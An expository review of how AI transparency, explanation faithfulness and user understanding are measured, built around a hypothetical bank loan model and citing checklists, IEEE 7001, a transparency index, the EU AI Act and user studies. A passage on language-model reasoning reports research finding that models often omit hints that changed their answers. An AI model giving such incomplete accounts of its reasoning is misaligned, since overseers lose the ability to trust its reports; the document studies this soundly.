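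Calibrated trust is unusual in spanning more than one cell. It is a match between the model's actual success rate and the rate officers expect, so a study has to measure both. Even when the two rates match perfectly, officers may have no idea which outputs are wrong. Jacovi and Miller give the example of a model that is right only half the time on a yes-or-no task, which is no better than chance. If an explanation shows that the model does well on certain kinds of case, people can use it for those cases, even though its overall accuracy has not changed.

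### A testable specification for the loan model

The bank can now replace "our model is transparent, scrutable and appropriately trusted" with three testable claims. The figures below are invented.

For transparency, the people are applicants whom the bank has refused in the past six months, and the system is the current model and refusal notice. Each applicant reads a notice, then sees ten altered versions of the file and judges whether each change would raise or lower the score. The bank claims that at least 75% of applicants will get eight or more right. An applicant who guesses has a 5.5% chance of getting that many right, so a result near 75% could not be luck.

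For scrutability, each applicant has 20 minutes with a realistic file that contains one wrong entry. The bank claims that at least 80% will find the entry and report it in a way that leads staff to correct it and rerun the model. It also has to claim that few applicants, say no more than 10%, will report a correct entry as wrong, because otherwise a person who disputes every line would pass.

For calibrated trust, loan officers each estimate what share of the applicants approved by the model will repay, with separate estimates for salaried and self-employed applicants. The bank claims that at least 80% of officers will be within ten percentage points of the true share for both groups. The claim covers only approved applicants because nobody learns whether refused applicants would have repaid.

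None of these claims covers how applicants or officers feel. To claim that applicants feel well informed, the bank would need to add a fourth claim and a questionnaire. It would also have to test again after changing the model, the notice or the kind of customer it serves, because evidence that an instrument is valid in one context may not hold in another, as Wallach and colleagues stress.

The bank cannot derive the thresholds from statistics. With a threshold of 80%, one applicant in five may be unable to get a mistake corrected, and a consumer organisation could reasonably consider that unacceptable for mortgages but tolerable for store cards. The bank should debate the thresholds before it collects the data, when nobody yet knows which ones it will meet.

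### Whether a score can represent a norm

A critic may object that measurement misses the point, because a bank owes its applicants an explanation and that obligation can't be expressed as a percentage.

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) examines a close parallel in COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely defendants in the United States are to reoffend. Angwin and colleagues showed that it wrongly scored Black defendants as high risk more often than white ones. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that Black and white defendants with high-risk scores went on to reoffend at the same rate. Both claims can be true, and when the two groups reoffend at different rates, no such system can satisfy both standards of fairness. Jacobs and Wallach conclude that the two sides disagreed about what fairness is. Conducting this dispute about values in mathematical terms hid it from the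 people most affected.

This supports the critic up to a point, because better data would not have ended the dispute. Jacobs and Wallach still think researchers can measure contested ideas, provided they state which understanding they have chosen. Requiring everyone to agree on a single understanding first, as some research traditions do, would mean never measuring ideas like fairness. The same goes for transparency. If a bank shows that it meets a definition based on disclosure, a critic can accept the result and still reject the definition.

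The score may also fail to capture the chosen understanding. Jacobs and Wallach discuss American health systems that used models to select patients for extra care. The models were supposed to find patients with the greatest needs, but they predicted costs, and patients with poor access to care cost less than equally sick patients with good access. In one model that Obermeyer and colleagues analysed, only 18% of the selected patients were Black. A bank would repeat this mistake if it measured scrutability by counting the corrections that applicants submit. A low count might mean that the files contain few errors, or that applicants lack the time, the language skills or the hope of success needed to dispute them. Comparing the count with an independent audit of the files would help distinguish these explanations. Such checks make a measure more or less credible, and Jacobs and Wallach insist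 that validity is always a matter of degree.

They also count the consequences of using a measure as part of its validity. When American school districts judged teachers by changes in their students' test scores, some teachers taught to the test. A bank could similarly rewrite its notices around the ten altered files, which would raise its score without improving applicants' understanding. Changing the test files regularly would make this harder.

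The critic is right that passing a test does not by itself fulfil an obligation. A bank that meets all three claims has shown that certain people can do certain things, and whether that is enough is a moral question. But refusing to measure would not protect the norm, because the bank would still call its model transparent and applicants would have no definition to dispute.

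## Measuring what a system discloses

A researcher can learn a good deal about a system without recruiting participants. Checklists and graded scales record what its maker has disclosed, and faithfulness tests check an explanation against the model's behaviour. But a manual that nobody can follow can still get top scores on these measures, and so can an explanation that looks right but is false.

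### Checklists and who fills them in

*Evaluating Transparency in the Development of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Karanxha and Ofem, 2025) reviewed 28 studies that proposed or applied a method for evaluating AI transparency. Checklists were the most common instrument, used in nine studies. Nineteen studies cited a legal or ethical framework, but few connected their items to specific obligations, so a company could complete most of these checklists without learning which of its legal duties it had met. The counts are rough because Karanxha and Ofem looked at only 542 of nearly 60,000 search results, stopping on each list after ten irrelevant results in a row.

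They also found that tools from policy and governance often collect evidence without scoring it, while tools from software engineering score documents but rarely assess whether the information reaches people in a form they can use.

Organisations often score their own systems. Kowald, Scher and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI*, mention one checklist for doing this, the European Commission's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI. Such a checklist can help a bank, for example, find gaps before outsiders do. But outsiders should give the completed checklist little weight unless the bank also publishes the evidence behind it.

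### Levels for different audiences

A person living with a care robot and an investigator working out why it fell on someone need different information. IEEE 7001, which the engineering association IEEE lists as an active standard (IEEE, 2021), therefore grades a system separately for users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft that preceded it, which has a scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5 for each audience. Each level requires a particular feature, and the assessor decides only whether the system demonstrably has it. The table gives the paper's abbreviated version for robots.

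| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device that records the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, commands and movements |
| 3 | A function that answers "why did you just do that?" | A log in a standard format that includes high-level decisions |
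| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if …?" | A log that also includes the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

Investigators' levels build on one another. Users' levels do not, so a robot could answer "why" questions and come without a manual.

Winfield and colleagues grade an imaginary internet-connected teddy bear. It reaches levels 1 and 2 for users, because parents get a manual and an online visual guide, and level 1 for the public, because it announces itself as a robot when it wakes. It reaches level 2 for the other three audiences. These levels are rightly kept separate rather than combined into a total, because a system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for just one audience. Winfield and colleagues call a bare statement of compliance misleading. A buyer who reads only "compliant with IEEE 7001" can't know which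 audiences the system is transparent to, or at what level.

The draft also covers loan recommendation systems, but it has no obvious place for an applicant who is refused. The applicant is not a user of the bank's model, as a loan officer is, and seems to fit only under the general public. For that group, level 1 requires a system to identify itself as a machine. The bank could meet this requirement by telling applicants that a model had scored them.

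The draft's test for transparency also does not fully match its definition. The definition requires honest information about the causes of a decision, in a form that is meaningful to the recipient. Level 1 for users requires a manual, and one that no user can follow may well pass the test even though it fails the definition. Winfield and colleagues admit that they sometimes could not foresee what an audience would want transparency for, which made it hard to decide what to require or how to measure compliance. They report no trial in which two assessors graded the same system, so readers cannot tell how much a grade depends on the assessor.

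### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which includes checks on its scorers, grades companies on what they publish about foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators worth one point each. Of these, 34 cover what went into the model, such as data and computing power; 30 cover the model and its release; and 36 cover its use and effects. The average score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

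Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the team compiled reports on the other six from public sources. Two team members then independently scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and settled the other 138 by discussion. Finally, the companies saw their scores and could correct or add to their disclosures, which raised the average score by 9.71 points.

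Some of that agreement would have happened by chance. The average score before the companies replied was about 31, and two scorers who awarded points at random at that rate would agree 57% of the time (0.31² + 0.69²). A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here it is (0.894 − 0.57)/(1 − 0.57), or roughly 0.75, which is respectable, though less impressive than 89%. This suggests that the scorers applied the rules consistently, but it doesn't show that the rules reward the right things, and two members of one team are likely to share blind spots.

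Wan and colleagues acknowledge that in earlier editions companies earned points for disclosures that were not useful, such as describing a language model as capable of "text generation". Under the new rule, a developer must name the capabilities it specifically optimised for in the later stages of training. Another new rule is more questionable: a developer that does not know how much energy its model took to train can earn the point by saying so and naming the supplier that does know. It is reasonable to reward candour, but a reader who sees the point awarded may assume that the energy figure is public. Equal weighting also makes the total harder to interpret, because an organisation chart counts for as much as an evaluation of the model's risks. Anyone using the index to judge a company should read the individual indicators and treat the total as a rough guide.

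Comparisons between years need even more care. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40.69 in 2025, which Wan and colleagues interpret as a decline in transparency. They may be right, since some companies did stop disclosing information. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. However, 55 of the 100 indicators were new and only nine were unchanged, the list of companies was different, and half as many submitted reports. We therefore can't tell from the averages alone whether companies disclosed less or the test became harder. Comparing the same companies on the nine unchanged indicators would be fairer, but would cover only a small part of the index.

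A company can also score zero because the searcher missed information it had published. For the six companies without reports of their own, the team ran an AI agent alongside the human search. On average, the agent found additional information on 13 indicators per company and missed information on eight that the human searchers had found. It also returned irrelevant material that experts had to remove. Some facts were therefore technically disclosed even though specialists looking for them did not find them, and an ordinary customer would have had little chance of doing so.

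### What Article 13 of the AI Act asks a provider to show

Few checklists trace their items to legal duties, so we do this here for one law, the EU's AI Act. Article 13 sets the transparency duty for high-risk systems, which include models that assess people's creditworthiness. If the bank bought its loan model from a vendor, the vendor is the "provider" and the bank is the "deployer", and Article 13 covers what the provider must tell the deployer. Other provisions set out the applicant's rights.

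The table pairs some of the duties from the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page with evidence for the loan model. The evidence in the second and third columns is a suggestion and not part of the law.

| Duty | What the vendor can put on paper | What the paper leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately | A description of the score and the explanation screen | Whether loan officers read the score correctly |
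| Instructions are concise, complete, correct, clear and comprehensible | The instructions | Whether officers can find and understand what they need |
| Instructions state the expected accuracy and what may affect it | Test results, with the measure used | Whether the results hold for this bank's customers |
| Where applicable, they describe the system's ability to provide information that explains its output | The name and settings of the explanation method | Whether the explanations are faithful |
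| When appropriate, they state performance for specific groups | Error rates for salaried and self-employed applicants | Whether the vendor chose the groups that matter |

An auditor can tick off most of the second column in an afternoon, but the general duties at the top of the table are harder to check. Article 13 requires a system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output", so the bank's staff must be able to interpret it. Documents are evidence that they can, but only a test with staff would show it directly. A vendor that has ticked every item on the list may therefore have met only the easier requirements.

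None of this binds the vendor yet. Article 13 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed the rules for high-risk systems when it came into force on 27 July. Under the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, including credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products already covered by EU safety law. The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) mention, as one of the problems behind the change, the late arrival of technical standards meant to give providers practical guidance on how to comply. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page lists one on transparency, prEN 18229-2, as a draft.

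Other transparency rules, in Article 50, have applied since 2 August 2026, including a duty to tell people that they are interacting with an AI system. A vendor that advertises compliance with "the AI Act's transparency rules" in late 2026 may mean only that it meets this duty.

### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

A vendor could describe its explanation method in full, and the explanations could still be wrong about the model. The usual check is a deletion test, which means masking features and rerunning the model.

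The bank's model gave the applicant 520 points, against an average of 600, and SHAP attributed 50 of the missing 80 points to debt and 30 to income. To check this, the tester first removes the debt figure. Most models can't run with a blank, so the tester substitutes other applicants' debts one at a time and averages the resulting scores, which gives 580. The tester then restores the original debt and repeats the process with income, and with a feature that the explanation treated as irrelevant.

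| Removed | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 520 | – |
| Length of residence | 520 | 0 |
| Income | 560 | +40 |
| Debt | 580 | +60 |
| Income and debt | 600 | +80 |

The explanation passes the test because debt matters most, income comes next and length of residence makes no difference. If the refusal notice had given length of residence as the main reason, it would have failed. The changes differ in size from SHAP's values because an applicant with both low income and high debt loses 20 more points than the two would take away separately. Deleting either feature removes those 20 points, so the changes of 40 and 60 count them twice and add up to 100, while SHAP divides them between the two features.

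When a model has dozens of features, testers delete them cumulatively in order of claimed importance and plot the score at each step. If the ranking is faithful, the score should change sooner than when they delete features in random order. They can also do the reverse and keep only the named features, as they do to measure the probability of sufficiency.

The test has several known flaws, and the choice of replacement value causes the most trouble. Setting the debt to zero, setting it to the average and substituting other applicants' debts measure different things, so they can give different results. Some replacements also create unrealistic applicants. If the tester gives someone who earns €1,200 a month another applicant's €400,000 mortgage, the model has to score a kind of file that was not in its training data, and the change in the score may reflect how unusual the file is more than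 how important debt is.

Overlapping features can make a true explanation fail a deletion test. Suppose another model sees both total debt and monthly repayments, and deducts 80 points if either is high. When both are high, an explanation that names only total debt is correct but incomplete. If the tester deletes total debt, the repayments still trigger the deduction and the score does not change. Deleting both would reveal the effect, but the tester would have to think of trying that pair, and 20 features have more than a million possible combinations.

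The result also depends on whether the tester looks at scores or decisions. If the bank's cut-off is 590, the applicant in the table is still refused when the tester deletes either debt or income alone. A test that counts changed decisions, as the probability of necessity does, would therefore identify neither as a reason for the refusal, although together they account for the whole shortfall.

Finally, the test is biased towards explanation methods that work the same way it does. A method that ranked features by deleting each one and measuring the change would get a perfect mark from a tester who used the same replacements, even if those replacements were flawed. A careful tester would therefore try more than one kind of replacement, delete overlapping features together, and report changes in the system's score as well as in its decision. If the result depends on the replacement, the tester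 should say so rather than pick one.

### The other automated metrics

Deletion tests are among many metrics that need no human participants. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) collected such metrics from 362 publications and sorted them into 41 groups. They classify the groups by seven qualities an explanation should have. One is fidelity, their word for faithfulness. The others are, roughly, parsimony (being brief), plausibility (looking right to people), coverage (applying to many cases), continuity (giving similar explanations for similar cases), consistency (giving the same explanation when repeated), and efficiency (needing little computation).

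None of these six can substitute for fidelity. A method that printed "too much debt" for every refused applicant would be brief, consistent and complete in its coverage, would need almost no computation, and would seem plausible to most loan officers. But its explanation would be false for everyone the model refused for another reason. A vendor's report of good results on "explanation quality metrics" is therefore of little use unless it names the metrics.

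Fidelity is also the hardest of the seven to verify, because there is usually no record of the model's real reasons to compare with the explanation. Dembinsky and colleagues note that different methods can produce conflicting explanations of the same output from the same model. A tester can partly address this problem by building a small model that uses only debt and checking whether the method names only debt. Failing this test casts serious doubt on a method, but a method that passes may still give wrong explanations for a model with thousands of times as many parameters.

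Asking people whether an explanation looks right does not establish whether it is faithful to the model. Dembinsky and colleagues illustrate this with a picture of a bird that a model labels correctly and a saliency map of the regions that supposedly determined the label. If the map highlights the bird, the model may have relied on the bird and the map may be faithful, or the model may have relied on the background and the map failed to show it. If the map highlights the background, either the model or the map is flawed. Someone looking at the map cannot tell these cases apart.

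A false map that looks odd may make people trust a good model slightly less, but it at least leads them to ask questions. A false map that looks sensible is more serious because it keeps people from scrutinizing a bad model. The same would happen at the bank if the screen read "high debt" while the model was relying on the applicant's postcode. The officer would have no reason to look further, and neither would a researcher who asked officers to rate the explanation.

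### Reasons written by language models

Reasons written by a language model are even harder to check, because they come without a list of weighted features that researchers could delete. Researchers can instead add a possible influence to the prompt and check whether the model mentions it. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), at the AI company Anthropic, did this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the answers. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the change, and a faithful account of the model's reasoning would have mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

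Both models date from early 2025 and newer ones have replaced them, so the percentages do not describe the systems a bank would buy today. The method is still useful because the tester knows one of the real causes of the answer, unlike in deletion tests on ordinary files. However, it only shows whether a model discloses the planted hint. A model that mentions the hint may still misreport everything else that influenced its answer.

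The Foundation Model Transparency Index has an indicator for whether users can see the reasoning text a model generates before its answer. The indicator covers access to this text but not its faithfulness, so a company can earn the point even if the text omits what determined the answer.

If the bank used a language model to assess applications and write its refusal letters, it could adapt Anthropic's test. It could add an irrelevant line to a few hundred test files, such as a note that the applicant had once complained about a branch, and compare the decisions with those on the same files without the line. It would then read the letters wherever the decision changed. If they mentioned debt and income but never the complaint, the bank would know that even convincing letters could leave out a real reason for the decision.

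## Measuring whether people understand the system

A refusal notice can be faithful to the model and still confuse the applicant. The quickest way to check whether people understand a system is to ask them. In a typical study, participants take seconds to rate a statement such as "I understand how the AI made this recommendation" from 1 to 5. These ratings measure perceived transparency, and there is good evidence that people overrate their understanding. The alternative is to give people a task that should be hard without some understanding, such as predicting the model's output or the effect of a change, answering a quiz, or catching the model's mistakes.

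### Why people overrate their understanding

After the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil had people explain everyday devices and natural phenomena, the participants rated their own understanding lower. Their initial overconfidence is known as the illusion of explanatory depth. People mistake the memory of having looked at something for the ability to reproduce it, and if they can name the parts, they assume they know how the parts work together. An explanation has no obvious point at which it is complete, unlike an answer that names a capital city, so people can't tell how much they are missing. They also get little practice in explaining complicated things. *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (2025) notes, in a discussion of explainer videos, that it is still unclear how these causes combine.

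SHAP explanations seem likely to encourage the second mistake. An officer who sees that debt lowered one applicant's score by 50 points and income lowered it by 30 knows which features the model uses, but not how they will combine for the next applicant. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, tested this with people who played private lenders. Participants explored a table of loan requests, each with a predicted risk of default and cells shaded by SHAP value. They then wrote down how the model worked, took an eight-question test on its predictions and saw their results. At each stage they rated their understanding from 1 to 7. Forty people did this with a moderator on a video call and 107 did it alone online.

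| Moment of the rating | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | Not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After the test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing the test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Guessing would have produced about 1.9 right answers out of 8. The online group averaged 2.66 and the moderated group 2.85. Online participants stayed confident throughout the test and lowered their ratings only after seeing their results. Moderated participants lowered theirs earlier, when they had to explain the model in writing. They also spent longer on the writing (10.9 minutes, compared with 6.7 for the online group), so writing an explanation may reveal gaps in understanding only to people who put effort into it.

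A study can detect whether people overrate their understanding by asking them to rate it before the test, after the test, and again after they see their results. A fall in the last rating is not proof, because a low score may lower anyone's rating. If overconfidence is the cause, people who did well should show little or no fall. A more direct method is to ask people beforehand how many answers they expect to get right. An applicant who expects nine out of ten and gets six has overestimated by three, and researchers don't have to interpret what a 5 on a seven-point scale means.

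People's ratings of their own understanding before and after an explanation are hard to interpret without a test of what they understand. In *Better Together?* (2024), most participants gave the same rating before and after seeing explanations, yet said in conversation that they understood more. The explanations had shown them how much there was to know, so they had raised their standard for "good understanding".

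### Predicting the model's output

In forward simulation, participants read new cases and predict the model's output for each. The number of correct predictions can be misleading when the model gives one output most of the time. In an invented example, a loan officer reads 40 files, predicts whether the model will approve or refuse each one, and gets 30 right. But the model approves 32 of the files, so always answering "approve" would get 32 right. The score corrected for guessing is the officer's score minus this baseline, divided by the maximum score minus the baseline: (30 − 32)/(40 − 32) = −0.25. A perfect corrected score is 1, and 0 is no better than always answering "approve".

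The officer may still know something about the model despite the negative score. Suppose the 30 right answers were 24 of the 32 approvals and 6 of the 8 refusals, which is 75% of each. On a test with 20 approvals and 20 refusals, the same accuracy would again produce 30 right answers, but the baseline would be 20 and the corrected score 0.5. Researchers should balance the test files or at least report results for approvals and refusals separately. With random guessing as the baseline, the online participants in the lending study had a corrected score of only 0.13.

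Forward simulation is fairly easy to test because the researcher only has to run the model and doesn't need to know which borrowers repaid. Its main weakness is that people can predict many outputs from general knowledge. Any experienced loan officer expects a refusal for an applicant with large debts and no income. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) recommends including extra cases that the model gets wrong, where knowing the right answer doesn't help people predict the output. A comparison group that sees no explanations shows how much people can predict without them. Researchers must also check that the explanation doesn't reveal the answer, as a notice that reads "too much debt" would.

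People can also predict a model's outputs well while misunderstanding how it works. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 200 people predict whether a simulated AI would label a graph A or B. A highlighted region was supposed to mark the part of the graph that decided the label, and it overlapped the true region by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants predicted less accurately at 70% and 55% than at 100%, while the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with fully correct highlighting, only some participants did much better than chance. Some who predicted well described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI was using.

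The same could happen at the bank. An officer who thinks the model penalises renting will predict well as long as renters also have more debt, and will fail when renters without debt apply. Asking participants to state the rule in their own words would expose the misunderstanding, but someone then has to mark the answers.

### Predicting the effect of a change

In counterfactual simulation, participants see a case with the model's output and predict the output after a stated change. A refused applicant would find this more useful than predicting decisions about other people, because they want to know what paying off a loan would achieve. In the protocol of *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), the predictor answers first without an explanation and then with one, and any gain counts as the explanation's effect. With human participants, part of the gain may come from having a second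 try, so some of them should answer twice without an explanation.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used this method with 28 people and GPT-4, a language model from 2023. Participants saw the model's answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and predicted its answer to an altered version, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a sports car. Reading GPT-4's explanation raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Hong and Roth call the accuracy gain modest, and with so few participants it may be due to chance.

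The kind of change affected participants' accuracy far more than the explanation did. Without explanations, participants were right 82% of the time when the change swapped a word such as "all" for "some", and 36% of the time when it overturned an assumption behind the question. A researcher who picks easy changes will get high scores whatever the explanation, so the bank should test changes that its applicants could really make and publish how it chose them.

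People do even worse at tracing influences within a model's written reasoning. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) deleted single sentences from the reasoning that two models wrote for simple arithmetic problems, and had the models rewrite a later sentence. Eighty graduates tried to pick, from four sentences, the one whose deletion had changed the later sentence. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. In one example, the statement that each sprint is 60 metres depended on "let me break this down step by step" rather than on the earlier sentence that gave the distance. Few users need to trace these influences, and a rewritten sentence may not affect the final answer, but the result suggests that people who read such text to learn how a model reached its answer may misread it.

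These tests had short lists of possible answers, but nobody can list everything a model might write in free text. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) therefore proposes checking whether the pieces of information a reader expects appear in the new output.

### Spotting the model's errors

A loan officer most needs to understand a model when it is wrong. A researcher can test this understanding by including cases the model gets wrong and counting how often participants notice. The test is hard to run because someone has to know the right answers, and nobody knows whether refused applicants would have repaid. Catching a mistake also doesn't prove that an officer understands the model, since the officer may have relied only on knowledge of lending.

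In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 people to test whether simpler, more open models help. Participants estimated apartment prices with a model's assistance. In the first experiment, the model used either two features or eight, and participants saw either its formula or only its output. Its predictions for the ordinary apartments were the same in every version. People who saw the two-feature formula were best at predicting the model's output. They did not follow the model more closely than people who saw only the eight-feature model's output, although everyone would have done better, on average, by following the model.

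The experiment also included a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The model overpriced it badly because its formula added $350,000 for each bathroom. People who could see the formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people who could not. The second and fourth experiments produced the same result, but the third, in which participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, did not. In the fourth, the difference essentially disappeared when a message pointed out the unusual layout.

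Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that people who are busy with a formula overlook that an apartment is unusual. People who predict the model's inflated price may also anchor on their own prediction. The fourth experiment suggests that this anchoring cannot fully explain the difference, which appeared even though nobody had to predict the model's output. Either way, a bank can't conclude that its officers will catch the model's errors just because they can predict its output.

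In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Buçinca, Lin and colleagues found that the choice of task can even reverse a result. They used 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged, with 75% accuracy, whether a meal's fat content exceeded a given percentage. In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's decision, which the researchers call a proxy task. In the other, 102 people made the decision themselves, 65 of them with explanations. The explanation was either four similar meals or a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised.

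| Task and measure | Similar meals | Ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: correct | 64% | 64% |
| Predicting the AI: preferred this explanation | 62% | 38% |
| Deciding: preferred this explanation | 37% | 63% |
| Deciding: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Deciding: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

A designer who ran only the prediction task would have found no difference in performance between the two explanations. One who ran the decision task and went by preference would have chosen the ingredient lists, even though people caught fewer mistakes with them. Participants' ratings of their own understanding did not differ between the explanations either. Buçinca and colleagues think the two tasks gave different results because people have to study the explanation to predict the AI but can skip it when making a decision.

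Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results, but they compared only two kinds of explanation on one task and recruited separately for each experiment. Forward simulation is also sometimes a direct measure rather than a proxy. If the bank claims that applicants can predict how a change would affect their score, a prediction task tests that claim directly, but if it claims that its officers make better decisions, it should test their decisions.

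### Comprehension quizzes and the remaining use of self-ratings

A quiz can test facts that prediction tasks may miss, such as that a language model can be confident and wrong. Quizzes are quick to mark, but good questions take time to write. In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) gave a 13-question quiz to 61 people with no formal AI training, after each had used one of two tools that teach how language models work. The quiz's reliability was 0.76 on KR-20, a version of Cronbach's alpha for right-or-wrong answers. That is adequate for comparing groups, but one person's score could easily be off by a question or two.

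Every answer option for one question mentioned the model's "weights", a word that only one of the tools taught. Without that question, the gap between the groups shrank from 1.22 to 0.91 points, and neither gap was large enough to rule out chance. A quiz can easily test vocabulary this way. People may also remember facts they could not apply to a single loan file.

Other objective tests can be circular. In *Conversational Explanations* (2025), participants were asked to choose the most accurate of three image classifiers, which made the same decisions on five images but gave different explanations. The researchers had selected images for which the more accurate classifiers produced more reasonable explanations, so a participant could pass by picking the classifier whose explanations looked most sensible.

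Self-ratings may still help a researcher find people who do not understand the system, even if they do not show which explanation works better. In the quiz by Lincroft and colleagues, the two groups rated their understanding at 3.45 and 3.30 out of 5, although the first answered 57% of the questions correctly and the second 67%. Within each group, however, people who rated themselves higher tended to score higher (correlations of 0.44 and 0.52).

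*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) provides stronger evidence that ratings can miss differences between explanations. In the experiment, 189 people learned to choose the best age for claiming a US Social Security pension. One group received informative explanations, for example that someone with a long lifespan should claim later. A second received empty explanations, which said little more than that the best age depends on the person's details, and a third received none. On the test, the average error was 2.52 years with informative explanations, 3.05 with empty ones and 2.87 with none. The group given informative explanations clearly did better than the group given empty ones, yet both were equally satisfied with the AI. Participants who found the explanations more helpful made smaller errors (the correlation was −0.32), but they had seen their errors during the test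 and may have been judging their own performance.

Baer and colleagues also found that participants' self-ratings correlated with accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct. The ratings were therefore uninformative for people who had flawed explanations, whose understanding most needed checking. Some researchers still rely on self-ratings. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), for example, uses perceived understanding and perceived trust as its main outcomes. Such a study can show that people feel better informed, but not that they understand the system better.

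### Language models in place of participants

Because human participants are expensive, some researchers have a model make the predictions instead. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), for instance, trains a model to imitate the one being explained and measures how much the explanations improve the imitator's predictions.

So far, language models used in place of human participants have not behaved much like people. Hong and Roth found that a model's predictions matched those of their participants about 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Explanations improved a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger model's by about 15, averaged over a wider set of explanations, while people's accuracy improved by two points. A developer who had tested only with models would have greatly overestimated how much the explanations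 helped people.

Stand-ins may also barely use the explanations. Poché and colleagues gave language models only a task description and the names of the possible answers, and on several datasets the models still predicted more than 70% of another model's outputs. Adding explanations changed little. When the researchers replaced the names with labels such as "Class 1", the best-scoring explanation was a useless one that only revealed the hidden names. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), explanations from specially trained models helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong. Stand-ins may be useful for discarding poor explanations early, but they cannot support a claim about what applicants understand.

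### Who needs to understand

Most people arguably do not need to understand a lending model in any of these senses. An approved applicant has no reason to predict its outputs and might reasonably leave auditors to check that it works. Making every customer take a 40-file test would waste their time.

This is a good argument against testing everyone on everything, but some people need particular abilities. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Ma, 2024) gives the example of a refused applicant who wants to know how to get approved. That applicant needs to predict only how changes to their own file would affect the decision. If they have free expert help, as Vredenburgh proposes, the bank could test applicant and adviser together. A loan officer who can overrule the model has to catch its errors, which may not require the ability to predict its ordinary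 outputs.

Fewer people need to know how the model works in general. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues mention field workers who apply a decision rule themselves, and people who have to foresee where a model will fail. The researchers foresaw such a failure when they read the apartment formula and saw that it would misprice apartments with extra bathrooms. An auditor of the bank's model needs the same skill, and testing online volunteers is weak evidence of whether auditors have it.

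Even applicants who could rely on someone else's understanding are worse off if they overrate their own. An applicant who wrongly believes they have understood a notice may not ask an adviser about it, and may spend a year paying off the wrong debt.

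## Measuring whether people can inspect, correct and contest the system

An applicant who understands why they were refused may still be unable to do anything about it. To correct a mistake, they have to find out which assumptions about them the system uses, recognise which one is false, change it, and get a different output as a result. A test of scrutability should cover all four steps, but few do. Most studies with real participants stop once someone makes the change, and most studies of how the system responds use edits written by researchers or language models.

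### Tests in which people do the correcting

Tutor, a web-based teaching system by Czarkowski and Kay, added or left out passages of a lesson according to each student's answers to a few profile questions. Students could see what the system had changed for them and alter their answers at any time. *How to give the user a sense of control over the personalization* reports on three versions. In a field trial of the first, 29% of the 113 registered students explored the adaptation, and 27% of that group, about nine students, checked what the system had included or excluded. Some students never realised that they could change their answers. Czarkowski and Kay tried to fix these problems in a second version. Users still could not scrutinise it, so they redesigned the explanation completely.

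Five people tried the third version, thinking aloud as they worked. Each played Fred, a fictional student, and had to work out whether Fred's answers had affected a page, predict how the page would read with a different answer, and then change the answer. All five understood that the answers controlled the lessons, and four managed to change an answer. More of them had trouble finding the explanation, which was behind a link labelled "How was this page adapted to you?" at the bottom of the page. Three needed help to find it, one found it unaided, and a browser fault opened it automatically for the fifth.

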